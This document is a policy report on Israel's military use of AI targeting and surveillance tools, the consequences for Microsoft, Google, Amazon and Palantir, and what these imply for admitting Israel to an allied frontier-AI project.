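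It could not have followed them as fast. According to Ben Daniel, who cites an account in the newspaper Yedioth Ahronoth, the chief of staff told the cabinet two days into the war that the air force had struck 1,500 targets. Netanyahu asked why it had not struck 5,000. The chief of staff answered that the army did not have that many approved targets, a shortage that the software could relieve. In earlier wars, the slow work of building a case against each person had limited the number of strikes on homes, intentionally or not. Once software removed that limit, the number of deaths depended much more on the rules.

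The best argument for such tools is that they can make targeting more accurate. An analyst who sees satellite images, intercepts and agents' reports together is more likely to notice that a family has moved into a former weapons store. Software also isn't affected by fatigue or a desire for revenge. B., who had lost people on 7 October, had more trust in a statistical system than in a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. The military told The Washington Post, in a report carried by the NZ Herald, that its tools had "minimised collateral damage" and made the process more accurate.

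That may be true of a particular strike on a well-researched target. Showing that it was true of the whole war would require error rates with and without the software, which the military has not published. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, written about nine months into the war, accepts that AI can improve targeting but finds that Israel used it more for speed than for accuracy. The officers' accounts support this finding. The software saved time that could have been spent checking each target more carefully, but the officers said that commanders wanted more targets.

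### The 2026 film and the war with Iran

*NAZA*, a documentary by Rachel Szor and Yuval Abraham, the journalist who wrote the Lavender investigation, revived the dispute in the autumn of 2026. The title is the Hebrew military acronym for collateral damage. In the film, 24 Israeli intelligence officers describe how the army approved civilian deaths before each strike, according to NAZA Documentary, a website about the film. Both earlier investigations had far fewer witnesses, though some of the 24 may have spoken to Abraham before. Israel condemned the film when almost nobody had seen it, according to Columbia Journalism Review's *Collateral Damage*.

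Zlochin (2026), in *NAZA documentary twists IDF safeguards for civilians into a blood libel*, argues that the army calculated expected deaths in order to keep them low, and questions whether the witnesses had first-hand knowledge of the decisions they describe. That question is fair to ask about intelligence officers, who propose targets but do not approve strikes. Calculating expected deaths protects civilians if an army cancels strikes that would kill many of them, but much less if the limit for a junior militant is 15 or 20 civilian deaths.

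Israel has meanwhile used AI more widely, especially against Iran. It used a system called Fire Factory to plan air strikes on Gaza in 2021, according to IEMed (2025), a Mediterranean research institute in Barcelona. A newer system, LOCHEM, manages the planning of strikes on Iran and helps set priorities, the head of the army's AI unit said in an interview summarised in All Israel News' *AI boosted Israeli Air Force capabilities during Iran war*. During the war that began on 28 February 2026, a senior military official told ynet that the army's use of AI was unprecedented. AI helped coordinate strikes in Iran and Lebanon, and a system called Tashan located missile launchers just after they fired.

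A launcher that has just fired is a much clearer military target than a man with a suspicious pattern of phone calls, so these uses raise fewer doubts about whether Israel is distinguishing military targets from civilian ones. Less is known about how AI selected other targets. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) attributes the opening strike on Iran's leaders to years of work by Unit 8200 and the Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service. Dawn reports that experts believe AI helped choose targets for the thousands of American and Israeli strikes, but that nobody has confirmed exactly how.

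Chatham House's *The Iran war highlights the creeping use of AI in warfare* (2026) describes reports that American forces also used an AI system, Maven, for targeting information in Iran, and notes that NATO bought a version of it in 2025. Members of an allied project could therefore hardly exclude Israel just for using AI to find targets, and would have to object to the rules under which it did so in Gaza.

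### Israel's position on international rules

Israel has generally resisted new international rules on military AI. Governments have discussed autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human intervention, at the United Nations in Geneva since 2014. Israel has argued there that the existing laws of war are sufficient and that autonomy can make weapons more accurate. It attended a summit on responsible military AI in The Hague in February 2023, but did not join the more than 60 states that endorsed the non-binding closing statement. That December, it abstained when the UN General Assembly voted 152 to 4 to adopt its first resolution on autonomous weapons, which was also non-binding.

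Israel has a commercial reason for caution as well as a military one. A strict treaty could restrict sales of the Harpy drone, which attacks radars without an operator choosing each target.

A treaty on autonomous weapons might not cover the Gospel or Lavender, because a person approves each target before an attack. Even a 20-second approval would satisfy a rule that required only a human decision. An allied project that wanted to prevent its model from being used this way would need more precise terms, such as a minimum standard of evidence for each target and records that other members could inspect. The project could enforce these terms most easily if the model stayed in the project's own data centres, where it could see how members used the model and cut off their access. Once a member's army had a copy of the weights on its own computers, the project would have to rely on the army's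 account of how it used them.

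## What association with Israel's military AI has cost companies and partners

Microsoft is the clearest case of a company harmed by working with Israel's military. Since 2024 it has faced staff protests, hired outside lawyers to investigate, cut off some of its services and lost several managers of its Israeli business. Google, Amazon and Palantir have kept comparable contracts with less visible damage. European governments have restricted arms exports and proposed limits on research money, but they were reacting to the war in Gaza as a whole and said little about AI. An allied AI project's rules could limit how a member uses a model, but they could not calm voters angry about a war.

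### The phone calls that Unit 8200 stored with Microsoft

In August 2025 the Guardian, +972 Magazine and Local Call reported that Israel's Unit 8200 was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's Azure cloud. The reporters had interviewed 11 Microsoft and Israeli sources and obtained internal company documents, according to Italy's Il Sole 24 Ore. Arab News' *Israel’s Unit 8200 used Microsoft cloud* dates the storage to 2022, after a meeting in late 2021 between Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and the unit's commander, Yossi Sariel. Microsoft has said that Nadella did not know the unit was storing intercepted calls on Azure.

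With almost unlimited storage, Unit 8200 could record everyone's calls, rather than choosing whose to keep, and search them later when a person became of interest. People in the unit described the scale as "a million calls an hour". Three of them told the reporters that officers had used the recordings to plan air strikes and justify arrests, according to the Institute for Human Rights and Business' *Business responsibility in the Israeli-Palestine conflict* (2026).

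The institute also says that Microsoft engineers in Israel, some of them veterans of Unit 8200, worked closely with the unit, adapting Azure to its needs and building it a separate section with stronger security. The Guardian estimated that Microsoft gave Israeli military intelligence $10 million worth of engineering support during the war, totaling 19,000 hours, or about a year's work for nine or ten people. The $10 million was less than 0.01% of Microsoft's annual revenue, a small sum for the trouble the company risked.

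Phone calls can be stored without AI, but the recordings became much more useful once software could transcribe, translate and search them, because nobody could listen to millions of calls a day.

### What the Associated Press found about commercial AI models

The Associated Press had described that software six months earlier. Mednick, Burke and Biesecker (2025) reviewed internal Microsoft data for *Israel's use of Microsoft and OpenAI raises questions* and found that in March 2024 the Israeli military used Microsoft and OpenAI models nearly 200 times as much as in the week before the October 2023 attack. By July 2024 the military's data on Microsoft's servers had doubled to more than 13.6 petabytes, about 350 times the space needed to store every book in the Library of Congress.

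The 200-fold increase may be less dramatic than it sounds, because the military could have been using the models very little before the war. The data also do not show which OpenAI models it used or for which tasks, beyond heavy use of transcription and translation. An Israeli intelligence officer described using Azure to search long texts for conversations between two people, or for people giving each other directions. The army could then compare the results with its own targeting systems to find a location.

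Mistakes in this work can be deadly. Another officer had seen targeting errors caused by wrong machine translations from Arabic into Hebrew. The military requires an Arabic speaker to check translations, and it told the AP that its tools had often reduced civilian casualties. OpenAI has acknowledged that its transcription model, Whisper, sometimes invents sentences, though the AP did not establish that the military used Whisper.

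OpenAI told the AP that it had no partnership with Israel's military. It refused to give Unit 8200 direct access, but the military bought OpenAI's models through Azure. A joint project that let companies resell its model would have the same problem unless it required the resellers to apply its rules.

### Two reviews with different results

In May 2025 Microsoft (2025) announced that its first review, carried out internally and by an unnamed outside firm, had found no evidence that its technology had been used to target or harm people in Gaza. The review included interviews with dozens of employees. Microsoft confirmed that it sold cloud and AI services to the defence ministry and had given Israel limited emergency help to find hostages after October 2023. Biesecker, Burke and Mednick (2025), in *Microsoft says it provided AI to Israeli military for war*, wrote that this appeared to be the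 company's first public acknowledgement of how deeply it was involved.

The review behind Microsoft's "no evidence" statement did not cover customers' own servers or clouds run by other companies, because Microsoft cannot see what customers do with its software there.

After the Guardian's report in August, Microsoft hired the law firm Covington & Burling for a second review. The investigators read Microsoft's emails, financial records and internal documents but did not open the Israeli defence ministry's files, because Microsoft promises its customers privacy. On 25 September 2025 Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told employees in a message published as *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that the records supported parts of the report. He cited the ministry's use of Azure storage in the Netherlands and of AI services. He said Microsoft had shut off some of the ministry's subscriptions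 because it does not provide technology for the mass surveillance of civilians.

The first review may have failed because the people who knew most did not tell the investigators. Davies and Abraham (2026) report in *Microsoft to tighten human rights measures after inquiry* that senior executives worried that some Israeli employees had not been fully open about what they knew. Several employees who managed projects with Unit 8200 had served in it or were still reservists. People familiar with the inquiry said it examined how some staff in Tel Aviv felt torn between their duties to the company and their support for the army after the October attack.

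An Israeli engineer with a military security clearance may be legally unable to tell a foreign employer what the army is doing with the employer's product, so the employer could be misinformed even if the engineer is honest. This is the part of the case that should worry an allied project most. A project could reduce the risk by having people without ties to a member's army supervise that army's use of the model.

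Microsoft learned from journalists how the army was using its service, even though the recordings were in the company's own data centre. Smith said the Guardian's sources had information that Microsoft could not get without breaking its privacy commitments. If a joint project wanted to check how members' armies used its model, the members would have to agree in advance to let inspectors read the records.

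### What Microsoft withdrew and what it still sells

Microsoft disabled specific storage and AI services but kept the rest of its business with Israel's defence ministry. Its final report of June 2026, *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up*, lists software, professional services, cloud services and AI services, including translation, among those the company still provides. Microsoft also still helps defend Israel against cyberattacks. The ministry had a chance to show that its use of the disabled services complied with Microsoft's terms, but Microsoft has not published the ministry's answer.

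The decision did not end the surveillance. Unit 8200 seems to have moved the recordings out of the Netherlands within days of the August report, according to Guardian extracts published by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. Intelligence sources said the unit planned to put them on Amazon's cloud, and neither Amazon nor the army commented. Lawfare, a website on national security law, reports that Israeli military officials told local media the unit had expected the cut-off and backed up its data. The officials had reason to play down the damage, but their account is plausible because the unit had about seven weeks between the report and the cut-off.

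A supplier has little power over a customer that can take its data to a competitor. An allied project might have more power over a member, because the member could not easily replace a frontier model it was not allowed to copy. The project would lose that advantage if American companies sold Israel's army a model nearly as good.

The June report also announces changes for future contracts. Microsoft is strengthening its checks before it signs deals related to national security, and plans to review such work again when political conditions or the project itself changes. It will also examine how it manages security clearances in some foreign countries. Employees have a new channel for reporting concerns anonymously. These measures address the weaknesses that the case exposed, but the company gives too little detail for outsiders to judge how strict the new checks are.

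### Protests, dismissals and the change of management in Israel

Microsoft employees had been protesting long before the review. In October 2024 Microsoft fired Hossam Nasr, who had helped organise an unauthorised vigil at its headquarters for Palestinians killed in Gaza. In May 2025 protesters interrupted most of the main speeches on the opening morning of Microsoft's developer conference, including Nadella's. In August activists set up camp at the headquarters and got into Smith's office, and Microsoft fired two of the employees involved, according to Globes' *Microsoft Israel chief leaves amid ethical controversy*.

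Members of the protesters' campaign, No Azure for Apartheid, want Microsoft to end all its contracts with Israel's military, not only those involving AI. At a conference in June 2026, they held signs accusing the company of powering genocide. In an October 2025 letter, Human Rights Watch (2025) and other groups made a narrower demand, asking Microsoft to suspend any business that contributed to serious abuses. The September cut-off met part of the letter's demand but could never have satisfied the campaign's. KIRO 7's *One year after protest, organizers say Microsoft still needs to cut ties* (2026) shows that the organisers were still campaigning in August 2026.

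The head of Microsoft's Israeli business, Alon Haimovich, left at the end of May 2026. Microsoft's *Israel Subsidiary Leadership Changes* (2026) praises the unit's strong growth and says only that Haimovich will take up new work in technology and AI. Globes reports instead that he left after a team from headquarters investigated whether the Israeli managers had hidden how the defence ministry used Microsoft's systems. Several managers responsible for governance also left, and Microsoft France temporarily took over the Israeli business. Microsoft declined to comment on the Globes report. The timing supports the report, but the company has never publicly connected the departures with the investigation.

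Privacy law was probably another reason for Microsoft's firmness. Some of the recordings were in the Netherlands, so the company could have faced legal trouble under Europe's strict rules on personal data. The Institute for Human Rights and Business thinks this risk alarmed Microsoft. It also says that outside journalism and legal review moved the company to act when employees' complaints had not. Investors were also asking questions. Globes reports that in December 2025 Norway's sovereign wealth fund planned to vote on a shareholder proposal for a report on the risks of working in countries with serious human rights problems. The proposal did not name Israel.

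Microsoft is now losing business as well. Its contract with the defence ministry comes up for renewal at the end of 2026, and both sides reportedly want a smaller one. According to estimates in Globes, military computing units have already moved much of their cloud work to Amazon and Google, and use Microsoft mostly for simple products such as office software.

These consequences are only partly due to AI. The surveillance led to the review, the cut-off and probably the management changes, but it relied on cloud storage at least as much as on AI, and it would have broken Microsoft's terms in peacetime too. The protests are mainly about the war, but they made the surveillance harder for Microsoft to ignore, so the company might have reacted more slowly to the same discovery about a less controversial customer.

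### Project Nimbus

In 2021 Google and Amazon won a contract that reportedly makes such a cut-off impossible. Under the $1.2 billion deal, called Project Nimbus, they provide cloud computing and AI to the Israeli government, including the military. They agreed to build data centres in Israel, which keeps government data out of reach of most foreign regulators. Microsoft had lost the tender, which is partly why its servers in Europe held some of the army's files.

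In October 2025 the Guardian, +972 Magazine and Local Call published details from leaked finance ministry documents, including a final version of the contract. According to The Wire, an Indian news site that republished the investigation, the first of two unusual terms bars Google and Amazon from restricting how Israel uses their products, even if that use breaks their terms of service. The Jerusalem Post adds that the companies may not suspend or revoke Israel's access over such a breach.

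The other term applies when a foreign court orders a cloud company to hand over Israel's data and forbids it to tell Israel. Under the reported terms, the company must then warn Israel with a coded payment that identifies the country. If it cannot legally send that signal, it must pay 100,000 shekels within 24 hours. The Jerusalem Post cites a legal opinion, obtained by the Guardian, that this would get around American and European law. Google and Amazon have denied evading their legal obligations.

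Google employees have protested against Nimbus since 2021. In April 2024 some of them occupied offices in New York and California, and Google fired 28 people. The campaign behind the sit-ins later said that Google had fired about 50 in total. As at Microsoft, many of the protesters objected to any work for Israel's government during the war, and they had little public information about what the army did with Google's AI.

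The protests have not ended the contract. Microsoft enforced its rules and lost military work, some of which went to Google and Amazon, which had reportedly signed away the right to enforce theirs. This gives suppliers a reason to ignore misuse, and governments that wanted them to act on it would have to set the same rules for all of them.

Israel would probably ask for terms like the reported ones in an allied AI project. It anticipated legal challenges over Gaza and the West Bank and negotiated protection against them before it moved its data. The other members would need nearly the opposite terms, including a right to suspend Israel's access to the model if its army broke the rules.

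### Palantir, Anthropic and Israel's reaction

Palantir, an American company that sells data analysis software to armies and intelligence agencies, has vocally supported Israel and agreed to a strategic partnership with it in January 2024. Its chief executive, Alex Karp, admits that some employees have left over this support, and there are protests in Britain against the company's work for the National Health Service. But the Institute for Human Rights and Business notes that the Pentagon, NATO and the British government have all signed contracts with Palantir. Working with Israel's military has not made Palantir unacceptable to the governments most likely to join an allied project.

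The United States has also had a dispute over how its military may use AI. In February 2026 Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its model for "any lawful use", because it thought this would allow fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans. The US government then labelled Anthropic a risk to the military supply chain, and Anthropic sued. A joint project would have to decide whether the model's developers or the member governments set the limits on its use, and the US government has shown that it dislikes limits set by companies.

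In its April 2026 strategy, the Israel Innovation Authority lists providers' terms of service that restrict defence work as a remaining risk to Israel's computing supply, and gives Microsoft as the example. It also lists damage to undersea cables and new conditions in foreign regulations. To address these risks, it proposes a small sovereign core of computing for defence and classified work, with commercial and allied computing for most other users.

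This would protect the army from the next cut-off. It would also reduce the other members' influence, because Israel would depend on the project for the newest model but not for the computers that run its military systems. Once Israel had a good enough model on those computers, the threat of suspension would be much weaker.

### European research money and university boycotts

On 28 July 2025 the European Commission proposed suspending part of Israel's participation in Horizon Europe, the EU's main research programme. The suspension would have kept Israeli companies out of the EIC Accelerator, which funds start-ups and small businesses with new technology. The Commission specifically mentioned technology with possible military uses, such as drones, cybersecurity and AI. Israeli universities could still have taken part in joint research.

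This is the European measure most closely connected with AI, but the Commission's reason for it was the humanitarian situation in Gaza. It argued that Israel had violated the human rights clause in its association agreement with the EU. It did not accuse any of the start-ups of helping to select targets. AI companies would have lost money because their products might have military uses, whether or not the army had bought them.

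The proposal needed the support of at least 15 of the 27 member states, representing at least 65% of the EU's population. Germany and Italy, which together have about 32% of the population, withheld their support. They needed only a little help from smaller states to block the proposal, and it had not passed by the end of 2025. Eleven months after making the proposal, the Commission signed the Pax Silica declaration, which Israel had signed at the launch. The Commission evidently did not consider Israel's conduct in Gaza a reason to stay out of a supply-chain coalition.

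Universities have gone further than governments. Ghent University in Belgium decided in 2024 to end its partnerships with Israeli universities and research institutions, and Trinity College Dublin decided in 2025 to cut its ties. In May 2024 the Spanish rectors' conference, which represents 76 universities, pledged to review its members' agreements with Israeli institutions and suspend those with partners that had not shown a firm commitment to peace.

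These boycotts are about the war and the universities' links with the army in general, and few single out AI. They could still affect an AI project, since a computer scientist in Ghent might refuse to work with a colleague from the Technion even if both governments had approved it. Research at a secure government site would be less exposed to boycotts than research at universities, where staff and students have more influence over partnerships.

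### Arms restrictions by likely members

Four of the eight countries that Forethought would make founders alongside the United States have restricted arms exports to Israel during the war:

- Canada stopped approving new permits in January 2024 and later suspended about 30 existing ones.
- Britain suspended about 30 of its 350 licences in September 2024, covering equipment that the army might use in Gaza.
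- The Netherlands began in April 2025 to check direct exports of military and dual-use goods to Israel one by one.
- Germany stopped approving equipment that could be used in Gaza in August 2025, and lifted the restriction that November, after a ceasefire.

In the autumn of 2025, Spain, which the Diffusion Rule had placed in the first tier for AI chips, adopted a broader embargo that includes dual-use goods. Its government can make exceptions in the national interest.

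These governments acted because of the risk that Israel would use their equipment to violate the laws of war. None based its decision on Lavender or the Gospel. Germany's reversal suggests that some restrictions will not outlast the fighting. The Dutch and Spanish measures are the most relevant to AI because they cover dual-use goods, which can include computing equipment.

The British decision also shows how a joint programme can protect a controversial partner. Britain exempted parts for the shared F-35 supply chain from its suspension because it could not stop them from reaching Israel without disrupting deliveries to other countries that fly the aircraft. An AI project that ran its model from its own data centres could cut off one country's access without disrupting the others.

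Under Forethought's draft treaty, two thirds of the founders, or six of the nine, must agree to exclude a state that is willing to join. The four that restricted arms exports to Israel would need two more to agree, and they do not necessarily want to exclude Israel just because they block some weapons sales to it. They would be more likely to insist on conditions, above all a ban on using the model in Gaza or the West Bank.

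### American opinion and the new Congress

American voters' views matter most, because the United States would lead any such project. In a March 2025 Pew survey, 53% of American adults had an unfavourable view of Israel, up from 42% in 2022. The figure was 69% among Democrats and 37% among Republicans. In a Gallup poll that July, 32% of Americans approved of Israel's military action in Gaza, including 71% of Republicans and 8% of Democrats.

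Neither question was about AI, so the answers reflect the damage to Israel's reputation from the war, not from the targeting software. The partisan gap is a problem for a long project because a Republican president could admit Israel with the support of most Republican voters, and a Democratic successor would then inherit a member that most Democratic voters dislike. Companies and allied governments would have to plan for both administrations.

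Democrats in Congress have moved in the same direction as their voters, though not as far. In July 2025, 27 of the 47 senators in the Democratic caucus voted to block a sale of rifles to Israel. The resolution failed because Republicans opposed it.

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026 and take control in January 2027. They could then pass such a resolution if enough of them agreed, but President Trump could veto it, and overriding a veto takes two thirds of each house. They will have more power over cooperation that requires new laws or money. FDD's proposals for joint AI research and a US–Israel AI centre need a majority to pass, so if the outgoing Congress does not adopt them in December, supporters will have to persuade the new Democratic leaders.

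That would have some chance of success. Democratic senators joined Rubio in sponsoring the 2021 bill for such a centre, and a senator who votes against rifles can still support research on medicine or cyber defence. But the war has changed Democratic opinion since 2021. The new majority could accept civilian cooperation but demand rules on military use, or it could hold hearings on what American companies have sold to Unit 8200.

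### Whether Israel's membership has kept other states away

The known disputes over membership of Pax Silica concern Taiwan, Canada and states that join China's rival organisation, and none is known to have been about Israel. A government's refusal to join an AI framework because Israel was in it would be the best direct evidence that Israel's presence does political damage. The absence of a known dispute over Israel is only weak evidence that it does none, because a government that stayed out over Israel might prefer not to say so.

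There is better evidence that some states with strong reasons to object have joined Pax Silica anyway. *A Peace Etched in Silicon* (2026), a Jerusalem Strategic Tribune essay by former State Department adviser Ryan Fedasiuk, uses Qatar as its main example. Fedasiuk writes that Israel and Qatar joined within 48 hours of each other in January 2026, and that AI has achieved what decades of diplomacy could not. His dates are slightly off, since Israel had signed the declaration in December, but Qatar did join in January despite the Israeli attack on Doha, and the UAE joined the same month.

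Fedasiuk expects the ties to last because AI is a decades-long engineering project, and a country that builds on American chips, cloud services and models would find it costly to switch. The essay's best example is Fort Foundry One, a chip factory planned in Israel under a 99-year lease, with contributions from a dozen countries. Fedasiuk also lists Norwegian sovereign wealth among the coalition's resources. Globes connected the Norwegian fund with the shareholder proposal at Microsoft, so a country can evidently work with Israel on supply chains while its investors ask hard questions about human rights.

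The Gulf states' example is less reassuring for a project that would share a frontier model. Qatar and the UAE wanted American chips and investment, and the non-binding declaration they signed did not require them to give Israel anything. Their rulers do not have to win elections. In a joint project, a Dutch or Canadian government would have to explain to its voters why a model they had paid for was available to the Israeli army, and could lose office over it.
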